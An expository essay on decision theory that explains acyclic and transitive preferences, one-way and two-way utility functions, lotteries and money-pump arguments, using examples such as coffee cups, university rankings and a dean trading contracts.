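# Acyclic preferences, money pumps and what a utility function says about an agent

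## Preferences, cycles and utility functions

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices relate to one another. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything able to deliberate and act. Its preferences are comparisons between options. Theorists would like to assign each option a number so that following the agent's preferences means choosing the available option with the highest number. An assignment of numbers that reflects an agent's preferences is called a utility function.

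Not all preferences can be represented by a utility function. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and no numbers can represent them because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Economists in particular have long treated such cycles as a failure of rationality. Whether they are right depends partly on what the agent stands to lose and partly on some definitions that are easy to confuse.

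### Three cups of coffee

Suppose a coffee drinker has three cups in front of her. Cup A has one lump of sugar, cup B two and cup C three. She cannot taste a difference of one lump, and when she cannot taste a difference she prefers less sugar, to keep her intake down. So she prefers A to B and B to C. She can taste the difference between A and C, and she has a sweet tooth. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens its defence of the standard conditions on rational preference with this example, in which she prefers C to A because it is sweeter. This section leaves her preference between A and C open for now, to make the vocabulary easier to learn.

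The definitions here all use one relation, that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. The drinker strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when she ranks A at least as high as B but does not rank B at least as high as A. She is indifferent between two cups when she ranks each at least as high as the other, and has a preferential gap between them when she ranks neither at least as high as the other. Fishburn (1968) drew the same distinctions in his survey *Utility Theory* and called two options with a gap between them incomparable. Since a strict preference for A over B excludes a strict preference for B over A, a cycle of strict preferences must have at least three options.

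Indifference and a gap look alike from the outside, because in both cases the drinker may take either cup. The difference shows when one cup gets slightly worse. A souring of A, written A−, is an option just like A but certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, such as the same cup for ten cents more. If the drinker is indifferent between A and C, she prefers C to A−. If she has a gap between them, because she cannot weigh her health against her pleasure, she may have no preference between C and A− either. *Money-Pump Arguments* stipulates this difference. Without some such difference, replacing every indifference with a gap would not change the agent's conduct.

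Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. It rules out only gaps in the ranking. How demanding this is depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, they are automatically complete, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, provided the agent has to choose something. But most philosophers and decision theorists think of preferences as judgements that explain choices, and an agent may have no judgement about a given pair.

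Transitivity requires that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Acyclicity is a weaker condition that rules out only cycles, which are chains of strict preferences that return to their start, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

Transitivity rules out cycles. Suppose the drinker has A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. She ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, so by transitivity she ranks A at least as high as C. But C ≻ A implies that she does not. Repeating this step along the chain rules out longer cycles. The proof does not use completeness, so it also applies to agents with gaps in their preferences.

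Acyclic preferences need not be transitive, as the drinker's open choice between A and C shows. She already has A ≻ B ≻ C. If she decides by health and also prefers A to C, her preferences are complete and transitive. If she decides by taste and prefers C to A, she has a cycle. If she has no preference between A and C, there is no cycle, because no strict preference leads from C back to A, but her preferences are still not transitive. If the lack of preference is a gap, transitivity fails because it requires her to rank A at least as high as C, and she does not. If she is indifferent, she ranks C at least as high as A, and A at least as high as B, so transitivity requires her to rank C at least as high as B, but she prefers B to C.

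A drinker who cared only about taste would break transitivity in another way. She cannot tell A from B or B from C, so she is indifferent within each pair, but she prefers C to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* classes her preferences as acyclic because only one of them is strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines "cyclic" more broadly, as any loop with at least one strict preference, which would include hers. The narrower definition is better for questions about utility, because her preferences still admit a kind of utility function, while the strict cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A admits none.

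### One-way and two-way representations

In the simplest sort of utility function, only the order of the numbers matters. For a drinker who just wants as little sugar as possible, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C work as well as 100, 7 and −4. Theorists have used two standards for how closely the order has to follow the preferences.

Under the stricter standard, one option has a higher number than another exactly when the agent strictly prefers it. This is a two-way representation, since the preferences can also be recovered from the numbers. For a finite set of options and an agent without gaps, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem in a slightly stronger form, where one option has at least as high a number as another exactly when the agent ranks it at least as high. This form also requires completeness,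 because one of any two numbers is always at least as high as the other.

The drinker who has A ≻ B ≻ C and no preference between A and C cannot have a two-way representation. A and C would have to get the same number, but A's number would also have to exceed B's, and B's would have to exceed C's. The drinker who cares only about taste cannot have one either, for a similar reason. A and B would have to get the same number, and so would B and C, but C's number would have to exceed A's.

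A one-way representation requires only that whenever the agent strictly prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number. A higher number need not mean a preference. The undecided drinker can therefore be represented by assigning 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C, where A's higher number reflects a preference over B but not over C. For the drinker who cares only about taste, C gets 2, A gets 1, and B can have any number.

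If the utility function assigns X a higher number than Y, it follows only that the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. This is enough to make the function useful for choosing. If the agent takes the option with the highest number, there is no available option she prefers to it, because any such option would have a higher number.

No utility function can meet even the one-way standard for the drinker with a full cycle, because A's number would have to be greater than itself. So acyclicity is necessary for a one-way representation. It is also sufficient when there are finitely many options, but this requires a proof.

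Many results in this area concern lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a given probability. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, a lottery with a 3/4 chance of an outcome with utility 1 and a 1/4 chance of an outcome with utility 0 has an expected utility of 3/4. Expected utility depends on the distances between the outcomes' utilities as well as their order.

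Fishburn (1975), in *Bounded One-Way Expected Utility*, applied the one-way standard to lotteries. Whenever the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery must have the higher expected utility. He noted that such a representation requires acyclic preferences, but that neither preference nor indifference has to be transitive. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had already developed a theory of expected utility for agents with incomplete preferences.

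A single one-way function doesn't show where an agent's preferences have gaps, but the set of all the functions that fit often does. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and has a gap between C and each of them. Some of the functions put C at the top and others put it at the bottom, but all of them put A above B, so the rankings they share are exactly the agent's preferences. This method works only if the preferences are transitive. Every function that fits the undecided coffee drinker's preferences puts A above C, even though she doesn't prefer A to C.

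### How a sensible chooser ends up with a cycle

An agent can have cyclic preferences without intending to. In Gustafsson's version of the example, where C ≻ A, the drinker has a decent reason for each of her three preferences, and all three follow from a single policy, which is to go by taste where she can taste a difference and by health where she cannot. The policy produces a cycle only because one lump is too little for her to notice and two are enough. If she could taste every lump, she would decide all three comparisons by taste and have C ≻ B ≻ A. If she could taste none of the sugar, she would decide all three by health and have A ≻ B ≻ C.

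She knows how many lumps are in each cup, so this isn't due to ignorance. She can even tell A from B by taste indirectly, because A tastes different from C and B does not.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that theories with transitive indifference assume people can discriminate perfectly between utilities, which they cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme case of a thousand cups containing from 0 to 999 grains of sugar, in one-grain steps. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain may be indifferent between every cup and its neighbour, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last. This alone makes indifference intransitive but does not create a cycle. The unnoticeable steps become strict preferences only with a tie-breaker, such as the wish to cut down on sugar.

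A cycle can also arise when every difference is noticeable. In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi imagines someone comparing three universities on research, teaching and external impact. This person considers the criteria roughly equally important and, of any two universities, prefers the one that does better on most of them. The ranks are as follows, with 1 the best.

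| Criterion | University A | University B | University C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Teaching | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| External impact | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A beats B on research and impact, so she prefers A to B. B beats C on research and teaching, so she prefers B to C. And C beats A on teaching and impact, so she prefers C to A.

If she had added up the ranks, each university would have scored 6 and she would have been indifferent among the three. In general, a chooser who ranks options by a total score can never have a cycle, because the scores are a utility function. Counting majorities ignores the margin on each criterion. A's drop from first to third on teaching counts as one lost criterion against B, the same as if it had lost by a single place. Someone who has only rankings, and no common scale for publications and degrees, has no margins to ignore, so this is no reason for them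 to avoid the method.

The structure is the same as in majority voting, with criteria in place of voters. Gustafsson traces the voting version to Condorcet in 1785, and the version with criteria goes back to May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*. May argued that because utility requires transitivity, utility theory cannot reflect, even approximately, the preferences people actually have in many economic situations. Only a two-way representation requires transitivity, but a majority cycle rules out a one-way representation too. How often people have such preferences was less clear. Fishburn, surveying the evidence in 1968, thought that May's results cast some doubt on transitivity for options with several dimensions, and he listed other experiments that supported it.

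A year later the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment, described by Nurmi, with a design similar to the coffee cups. Subjects chose between pairs from a series of five lotteries. The first offered $5.00 with probability 7/24, and each subsequent lottery lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24, so the last offered $4.00 with probability 11/24. A sizeable subgroup chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring lotteries but the better chance when comparing the first with the last, so their preferences were cyclic. This is understandable, since a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning is easy to disregard but a difference of 4/24 is not.

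These choosers may have made an easy mistake, so their cycles don't show that a fully rational agent could have one. Nurmi doesn't think this is a mistake, and regards intransitive preferences as quite reasonable when a choice involves several criteria. Gustafsson holds that cycles are irrational however good the reason for each step.

Two claims bear on that disagreement. The first is that cycles waste resources, because the right series of trades would lead the drinker to pay for a cup she could have kept for free. The second is that when we credit an agent with a utility function, we are really saying that its preferences contain no cycles. If the second claim is correct, describing an agent with a utility function, at least of the one-way kind, need not imply that it is pursuing some inner quantity, only that its strict preferences never form a cycle.

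## Acyclicity and the existence of a utility function

A cycle such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A rules out any utility function u, since u would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Conversely, if preferences over a finite set of options are acyclic, a one-way representation exists, meaning a function u with u(X) > u(Y) whenever X ≻ Y. The proof also shows how to construct u.

### Numbering the options

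An option is unbeaten if the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it. If preferences are acyclic, every finite set of options contains an unbeaten one. We can find it by starting with any option and repeatedly moving to one the agent strictly prefers to the current one. If the moves never stopped, they would eventually return to an earlier option, since there are only finitely many, and this would form a cycle. Acyclic preferences have no cycles, so the moves must stop, and they can only stop at an unbeaten option.

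We give this option the highest number and remove it. The preferences among the remaining options are still acyclic, because removing an option cannot create a cycle. So there is an unbeaten option among them too, and we give it the next number down. We repeat this until no options are left. If several options are unbeaten at some stage, we can choose any of them.

The resulting numbers are consistent with every strict preference. If X ≻ Y, then X beats Y for as long as X remains, so X leaves first and gets the higher number. Computer scientists call this procedure topological sorting and use it to order tasks when some must be done before others.

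Suppose a tenant is comparing five flats, A to E. She strictly prefers A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ D, D ≻ C and E ≻ D, and has no preference between the flats in each of the other five pairs. The procedure might run as follows.

| Flats left | Unbeaten | Flat removed | Its number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | A, E | A | 5 |
| B, C, D, E | B, E | E | 4 |
| B, C, D | B, D | B | 3 |
| C, D | D | D | 2 |
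| C | C | C | 1 |

Her preferences are not transitive, since she prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. The procedure works anyway. Removing E first, or D before B, would have given different numbers. There are five possible orders, and C comes last in each.

If she also preferred C to A, she would have a cycle. The procedure could still remove E first, but it would then get stuck, because for each remaining flat there would be another that she preferred to it. The procedure therefore also tests for cycles, since it gets stuck if and only if there is one.

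The size of the differences between the numbers means nothing here. A's number exceeds C's by 4, yet the tenant has no preference between them, while a difference of 1 between D and C goes with a strict preference. One could still recover her preferences from the numbers by adding a separate threshold for each pair and counting her as preferring the higher-numbered flat only if the difference exceeds the threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences over a finite set have a representation of this kind exactly when they are acyclic. Acyclicity is enough because we can take any one-way representation and set the threshold below the difference where the agent has a preference and above it where she has none, so the thresholds alone record where her preferences are missing.

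### What a two-way representation needs in addition

A two-way representation has no thresholds, so any difference in number means a strict preference. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and let Z be any other option. X's number is higher than Y's, so Z's number must be lower than X's, higher than Y's, or both. The agent must therefore prefer X to Z, Z to Y, or both.

The undecided coffee drinker violates this condition, because she prefers A to B, but neither A to C nor C to B. The drinker who cares only about taste also violates it, because she prefers C to A but has no preference between B and either of them.

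On a finite set, preferences that meet this condition have a two-way representation. To construct one, let u(X) be the number of options that the agent likes less than X.

- Suppose X ≻ Y. If the agent also prefers Y to some Z, the condition requires her to prefer Y to X or X to Z. She does not prefer Y to X, so she prefers X to Z. X therefore beats every option that Y beats, and it beats Y as well, so u(X) > u(Y).
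- Suppose instead that u(X) > u(Y). Then X beats some option Z that Y does not beat. If Z is Y itself, then X ≻ Y. If not, the condition requires the agent to prefer X to Y or Y to Z. She does not prefer Y to Z, so she prefers X to Y.

For an agent without gaps, the condition is equivalent to transitivity. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves that complete preferences are intransitive if and only if they contain a loop with at least one strict preference. The taste-only drinker's preferences contain such a loop. So for an agent without gaps, a one-way representation excludes loops made up entirely of strict preferences, and a two-way representation excludes any loop that contains a strict preference.

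Agents with gaps can avoid both kinds of loop without having transitive preferences. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, call preferences consistent if they contain no loop that includes a strict preference, a condition stronger than acyclicity but weaker than transitivity. The tenant's preferences are consistent if all her missing preferences are gaps. If they are all indifferences, her preferences are acyclic but not consistent, because she could go from A to B to C by strict preference and back to A by indifference.

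If the utility function must give indifferent options the same number, the agent's preferences must satisfy consistency. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, study such functions, which respect both strict preference and indifference but do not show where the gaps are. They call consistency "strong acyclicity" and prove it equivalent to several other conditions in the literature. When comparing theorems, it helps to check which kind of function each one concerns, because a result that requires strong acyclicity for Gorno and Monteiro's functions may require only acyclicity for one-way representations.

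### When there are infinitely many options

With infinitely many options, there may be no unbeaten option to remove first. For example, someone who always prefers more money has no unbeaten option among €1, €2, €3 and so on. She still has a utility function, because the number of euros is one.

Acyclic preferences have a one-way representation whenever the set of options is countable, meaning that the options can be put in a list, even an endless one. Y is below X if a chain of strict preferences leads from X down to Y. Let the first option on the list have a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and let u(X) be the total weight of the options below X. All the weights add up to at most 1, so u(X) is always finite.

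Suppose X ≻ Y. Every option below Y is also below X. Y is below X but not below itself, because that would require a cycle. So u(X) is greater than u(Y) by at least the weight of Y. In the example with money, €1 gets 0, €2 gets 1/2, €3 gets 3/4, and larger sums get numbers ever closer to 1.

If the preferences are also complete and transitive, the same formula gives a two-way representation, because indifferent options have the same options below them. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) treats the countable case as obvious and then considers uncountable sets, where a utility function may not exist even if preferences are complete and transitive.

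The economist Gérard Debreu published the standard example in 1954. It uses lexicographic (dictionary-order) preferences, which give one good absolute priority over another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*. Suppose a buyer compares cars by safety, and considers fuel economy only when two cars are equally safe. Each car has a safety score and an economy score, which can each be any real number from 0 to 1. The buyer's preferences are complete and transitive, so they contain no cycle.

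Gorno and Monteiro give a short proof that no utility function fits these preferences. Suppose there were one. For each safety score t, take the least and the most economical car with that score, (t, 0) and (t, 1). The buyer prefers (t, 1), so the function assigns it a higher number than (t, 0), and there is an interval between the two numbers. The intervals for different safety scores do not overlap, because the buyer prefers even the least economical car with a higher safety score to the most economical car with a lower one. Every interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals do not overlap, each contains a different one. There would then be at least as many fractions as safety scores, which is impossible because the safety scores are all the real numbers from 0 to 1, an uncountable set, and the set of fractions is countable.

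The proof assumes only that preferred cars get higher numbers, so it rules out a one-way representation as well as a two-way one. No utility function exists because the ranking has a separate step for each of uncountably many safety scores. Strict priority alone is compatible with a utility function. For example, if the safety score could only be a whole number of stars, the function "safety plus half of economy" would represent the buyer's preferences, since no gain in economy could make up for a lost star. If the safety score stayed continuous but economy had only two values, good and bad, the proof would still work.

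The main entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Debreu's example as showing that complete and transitive preferences may lack a utility function even on a finite set. This must be a slip, because such preferences always have a utility function on a finite set, and Debreu's example needs an uncountable one.

Debreu also showed that complete and transitive preferences have a utility function exactly when a countable set of options can serve as markers. This means that whenever the agent prefers X to Y, some marker ranks no higher than X and no lower than Y. For someone who prefers more money, where any real amount is possible, the rational amounts can serve as markers. The car buyer would need a marker between (t, 1) and (t, 0) for every safety score t. Any such marker must have safety score t, so no countable set is large enough. Gorno and Monteiro generalise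 Debreu's condition to agents whose preferences may be incomplete or intransitive.

Bossert and Suzumura cite a 1930 theorem of Szpilrajn, by which any transitive strict preference can be extended to a strict ranking of all the options, however many there are. For very large sets, the obstacle to a utility function is that such a ranking may not fit on the number line.

### An unbeaten option in every menu

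The option with the highest number is always unbeaten, but an agent can also look for an unbeaten option without using numbers. The economist Amartya Sen showed that an agent without gaps has an unbeaten option in every finite menu, meaning every finite set from which she might have to choose, if and only if her preferences are acyclic.

The first half of the proof is the same as above, since moving from each option to a preferred one must end at an unbeaten option. For the second half, suppose there is a cycle, and offer the agent a menu containing only the options in the cycle. For each option on the menu, there is another she prefers, so none is unbeaten. Neither half needs completeness, but completeness makes the result stronger, because the agent then ranks an unbeaten option at least as high as everything else on the menu, so it is a best option. Without completeness, an option might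 be unbeaten only because she cannot compare it with the others.

The result depends on every finite menu being possible, as *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) makes explicit. The coffee drinker with the full cycle has no best option when the menu is just the three cups. She would always have one if she only ever chose between two cups, or if every menu included a glass of juice that she preferred to all three.

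Acyclic preferences guarantee an unbeaten option, but finding it may require going back to options already rejected. Suppose the undecided drinker looks at the cups one by one and keeps the one she has unless she prefers the new one. She starts with C. She looks at A next and keeps C, because she has no preference between them. Then she looks at B and switches to it, because she prefers it to C. She ends up with B even though she prefers A to B and could have had A.

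If strict preference is transitive, a single pass through the menu is enough to find a best option. *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem* (Gammie 2026) contains a computer-checked proof of this kind, following Sen (1970). The proof adds options to the menu one at a time and replaces the current best option whenever the agent prefers the new one. No earlier option can be preferred to the new best option, because by transitivity it would also have been preferred to the old one. This step fails for the undecided drinker, who prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C.

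Acyclicity alone is not enough on infinite menus, as the example of the person who always wants more money shows. Mukherji (1977), in *The Existence of Choice Functions*, extended the result to compact menus, which for bundles of goods are menus that are bounded and include their own boundary. He assumed that, for any option, the set of options at least as good as it also includes its boundary. This assumption prevents an endless series of improvements from approaching a limit that is worse than all of them.

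An agent with cyclic preferences can still choose when no option is unbeaten. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the policy of choosing only unbeaten options the Maximization Rule, and considers an alternative for agents with cycles, the Uncovered-Choice Rule. This rule forbids choosing X only if some available option Y is preferred both to X and to everything on the menu that X is preferred to. If a drinker has a cycle of three cups, the rule permits all three. For example, she may choose A even though she prefers C to A, because she prefers A to B but doesn't prefer C to B. So the drinker can choose, but only by a rule that sometimes lets her take an option when she prefers another.

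### How much acyclicity excludes

One way to measure the strength of acyclicity is to count the patterns of preference it allows. Suppose the agent has a strict preference within every pair of options. With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each preference can go either way, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns. The acyclic ones correspond exactly to the rankings of the n options. Because the agent prefers one of any two options, each stage of the removal procedure has only one unbeaten option, so the procedure can produce only one ranking. The number of rankings is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

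| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Acyclic patterns | Acyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

With three options, acyclicity excludes only the two cycles, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and its reverse. With ten options there are 120 sets of three, and someone who settled every pair by tossing a coin would on average have a cycle in a quarter of them, or 30. Her preferences would be acyclic only if none of the 120 sets contained a cycle.

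When an agent strictly prefers one option in every pair, avoiding cycles of three is enough to avoid all longer ones. Suppose A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A. If she prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If she prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument shortens any longer cycle. But if she has no preference between A and C and none between B and D, she can have the cycle of four without any cycle of three. This is why *Money-Pump Arguments* treats the ban on three-option cycles, which it calls Three-Step Acyclicity, as a separate and weaker requirement.

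Acyclicity excludes much less if the agent may have no preference within some pairs, because a missing preference can break a cycle but can't create one. Each pair then has three possibilities instead of two. With three options, 25 of the 27 patterns are acyclic. With five, 29,281 of 59,049 are, almost half, and with ten, about one in 700 are.

The count shows that acyclicity is a substantial restriction once the options and the preferences between them are fixed. The shares don't estimate how many people have acyclic preferences, because people don't form their preferences at random. Anyone who ranks flats by rent alone, always preferring cheaper ones, will have acyclic preferences however many flats there are.

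The condition still allows all n! rankings. It restricts how preferences fit together but doesn't forbid any single preference. The health-conscious drinker with A ≻ B ≻ C satisfies it, and so does a drinker who wants as much sugar as possible. A is above B in exactly half of all rankings, so learning only that an agent's strict preferences form a ranking doesn't indicate which of the two she prefers.

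To predict a choice, one therefore has to know some of the agent's other preferences. Acyclicity can then be quite informative. If ten options form a strict ranking, the nine preferences between neighbours in that ranking determine the other 36, so someone who knows only those nine can predict the agent's choice from any menu of the ten options.

### What lotteries add

So far, only the order of the numbers has had meaning. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the numbers more meaning by considering preferences between lotteries. They proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four conditions, there is a utility function for the outcomes such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high.

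Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries. The third is independence. If the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, she must still prefer L when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The fourth is continuity. If she prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N must be better than M and another must be worse, where both gambles give some chance of L and some chance of N.

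We assign utilities by finding where the agent is indifferent. The health-conscious drinker, for example, has preferences A ≻ B ≻ C. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then offer her a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. She takes the gamble if p is close to 1 and B if p is close to 0. If she is indifferent when p is 3/4, then u(B) = 3/4.

This one measurement determines her preferences between all lotteries over the three cups. Suppose she is offered an even chance of B or C. By independence, she can replace B with the gamble she finds equally good, which gives her a 3/4 chance of A. Her overall chance of A is then 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and she gets C otherwise. So she prefers a lottery with a 2/5 chance of A and a 3/5 chance of C, because 2/5 is greater than 3/8.

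If the order alone mattered, u(B) could be any number between 0 and 1. Now it has to be 3/4, given the numbers for A and C. One can still choose a different zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but B always lies three quarters of the way from C to A.

Continuity excludes some absolute priorities, much as in the lexicographic example. Someone might prefer gaining a dollar to gaining nothing, and gaining nothing to dying, but refuse any risk of death for the dollar, however small. She violates continuity because no gamble between the dollar and death is better for her than gaining nothing. Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money-pump arguments, but says that for continuity he can find only an argument that is almost a money pump.

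Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with preferences and construct the utility function to reflect them, so utility in their sense is not a quantity of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the older view in economics, on which people preferred X to Y because X gave them more utility. The drinker's 3/4 summarises which gambles she would accept, and it would be the same whether she decided by imagining the taste of the coffee or by following her doctor's orders.

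The AI researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that the theorem has little content in a world without chance. If the agent can predict exactly what each action will lead to, it only ever chooses between certain outcomes, so independence and continuity don't constrain its choices. The only remaining condition is that it ranks outcomes transitively. Shah was arguing against the idea that the theorem alone could show that advanced AI systems would be dangerous. Whether a system is dangerous depends largely on which outcomes it ranks highly, and a transitive ranking can put any outcome at the top.

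He also suggests thinking of a utility function as a compact description of a choice procedure. One could describe how an agent chooses between any two of ten outcomes by listing its choice for each of the 45 pairs. If its choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes gives the same information. There are infinitely many lotteries over even three outcomes, so no list could cover every pair of lotteries, but one number for each outcome is enough.

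On this view, having a utility function is a real constraint, because most patterns of choice have no such short description. There are about 35 trillion ways to choose a preferred outcome from each pair among ten outcomes, and all but about 3.6 million of them contain a cycle and so do not correspond to any ranking. But preferences with a short description need not be simple or sensible, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows any assignment of numbers to the outcomes. The theorem also does not specify what counts as an outcome, which could be a cup of coffee or the entire history of how the agent came to get it.

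## How a cycle makes an agent pay for nothing

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that someone could use them to take an agent's money and give her nothing in return. It began with a story in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), in which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes imagined a Mr S. who is offered a choice of three jobs. They credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

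### The dean and the three contracts

Contract A would make Mr S. a full professor on $5,000, contract B an associate professor on $5,500, and contract C an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because one step in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary matters more to him than the difference in rank. A "cynical department head" hears of this and offers him B instead of C for $25, which Mr S. pays. The head then offers him A instead of B, and Mr S. pays another $25. Finally, the head points out that Mr S. prefers C to A and offers to arrange that exchange too.

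Gustafsson retells the story with a dean and a candidate who already holds contract A. The dean swaps A for C, C for B and B for A, charging her $20 each time. The candidate then has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. The term "money pump" for such an agent dates from 1965.

Davidson and colleagues also had an argument that involves no trading. They held that a rational choice selects an option to which no other is preferred, but whichever of the three jobs Mr S. chooses, he prefers one of the others. This version is called synchronic because everything happens at once. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that it contains the real point and that the bribes only dramatise it. Its advantage is that Mr S. cannot escape it by refusing to trade.

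Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, objects that this assumes preferences within pairs carry over to a choice among all three. Mr S. prefers C to A when those are the only jobs available, but it does not follow that he still does when he could also have B. He might take A from the full set without regret, or choose at random. Gustafsson had replied to a similar worry that we can stipulate that Mr S. has to choose, and that whichever job he chooses, he will then prefer another. Levy answers that the stipulation guarantees only that he chooses something. We can call the choice bad only if we judge it by his preferences within pairs, and whether those apply is the question.

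How damaging a cycle is depends on what it means to prefer one option to another. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz takes preferring B to C to mean judging that only B is worth choosing when B and C are the only options. On that reading, a cycle may be "benign", meaning that some of the options are still worth choosing from the whole set, or "vicious", meaning that none is. The person who compared three universities by counting criteria could plausibly regard all three as equally worth choosing, so her cycle would be benign. If a preference instead compares two outcomes regardless of what else is available, Levy's solution doesn't work. The trading arguments apply on either reading, because the dean only ever gives the candidate two things to choose between.

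### Why a candidate who looks ahead escapes

The standard money pump needs only one payment. The candidate starts with A, and the dean offers her C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, where A− is contract A less a payment small enough that she still prefers A− to B. If she follows her preferences at each step, she accepts all three offers and ends up with A−, although she could have kept A by refusing the first.

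This candidate treats every choice as if it were her last. Planning at the start would not be enough to save her. Suppose she chooses among the four contracts she could end up with by using the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which lets agents with cyclic preferences choose from larger menus. The rule excludes only A−, so she may plan to get B. She accepts the first two offers, but by then A is out of reach and she prefers A− to B. She therefore trades B for A−, because she didn't consider when making the plan whether she would stick to it.

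A better objection is that she did not know what was coming. A perfectly rational person can lose money to someone who knows more, so her loss is evidence about her preferences only if she would still lose when she knew the whole series of offers in advance. In the standard pump, she would not lose with that knowledge, because she could use backward induction, reasoning from the last offer back to the first.

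- At the third offer, she would choose between A− and B, and take A−.
- At the second offer, accepting would therefore lead to A−, and refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C to A, and presumably also to A−, so she would refuse.
- At the first offer, accepting would lead to C, and refusing would leave her with A. She accepts.

She makes one trade, stops at C and pays nothing. She prefers this outcome to the one she would have had if the dean had never approached her. Rabinowicz shows that looking ahead protects an agent in the same way in every pump of this design, however many offers there are, provided that the first refusal ends the trading. A candidate who correctly predicts where the trades will end accepts the first offer only if she prefers that result to what she already has.

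### A dean who repeats his offers

By the 1990s many philosophers thought that foresight protected agents from money pumps. In the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz found that it does so only if the trader doesn't repeat an offer that has been refused. Suppose there are three rounds, and if the candidate refuses an offer, the dean makes the same offer again in the next round. Her final outcome then depends only on how many times she trades. She has A after no trades, C after one, B after two and A− after three, and she prefers each of these to the one before.

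In the last round she would accept whatever the dean offered, because each trade is an improvement. She knows this in the second round, so refusing then would only mean making one fewer trade. If she holds C, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so she accepts. If she still holds A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so she accepts again. In the first round, therefore, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, and she accepts because she prefers A−. She makes all three trades knowing where they lead, and pays for the contract she had at the start. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for longer cycles and any number of rounds, as long as the payments never reverse her preferences.

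This reasoning has a gap. To decide about the first offer, the candidate has to predict what she would do after refusing it. But if the reasoning is right, refusing would be irrational, so she has to predict her own behaviour after an irrational choice. It isn't obvious that she should expect to choose rationally afterwards, since irrational choices might become a habit.

Gustafsson shows how such doubts can undermine the result. Suppose the candidate predicts that if she accepted the first offer, she would foolishly refuse the next two and keep C, but if she refused it, she would choose sensibly and end up with B. She prefers B to C, so she ought to refuse the first offer. Accepting it would be irrational, so the foolish behaviour she predicts would follow only an irrational choice. Her predictions are therefore consistent with her being rational as long as she has made no mistake, and she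 ends up with B without paying.

### Paying at the first offer

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) closed this gap by reversing the order of the offers and ending the trading as soon as the agent accepts one. In this Upfront Money Pump, the candidate again starts with A. The dean first invites her to pay a small sum and keep her contract, which would leave her with A−. If she refuses, he offers B for A. If she refuses that too, he offers C for A, and then leaves.

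| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A− | B, which she would take at the second offer | Accept |
| Second | B | C, which she would take at the third offer | Accept |
| Third | C | A | Accept |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. At the third offer, she would take C because she prefers it to A. At the second, refusing would lead her to C, so she would take B, which she prefers. At the first, refusing would lead her to B, so she takes A−, which she prefers to B. She therefore pays the dean to stop making offers, although she could have kept A without paying by refusing all three.

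The argument still involves predictions about what she would do after refusing, but it now relies on a much weaker assumption about her rationality. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that she stays rational, and expects to, as long as she has made no irrational choice.

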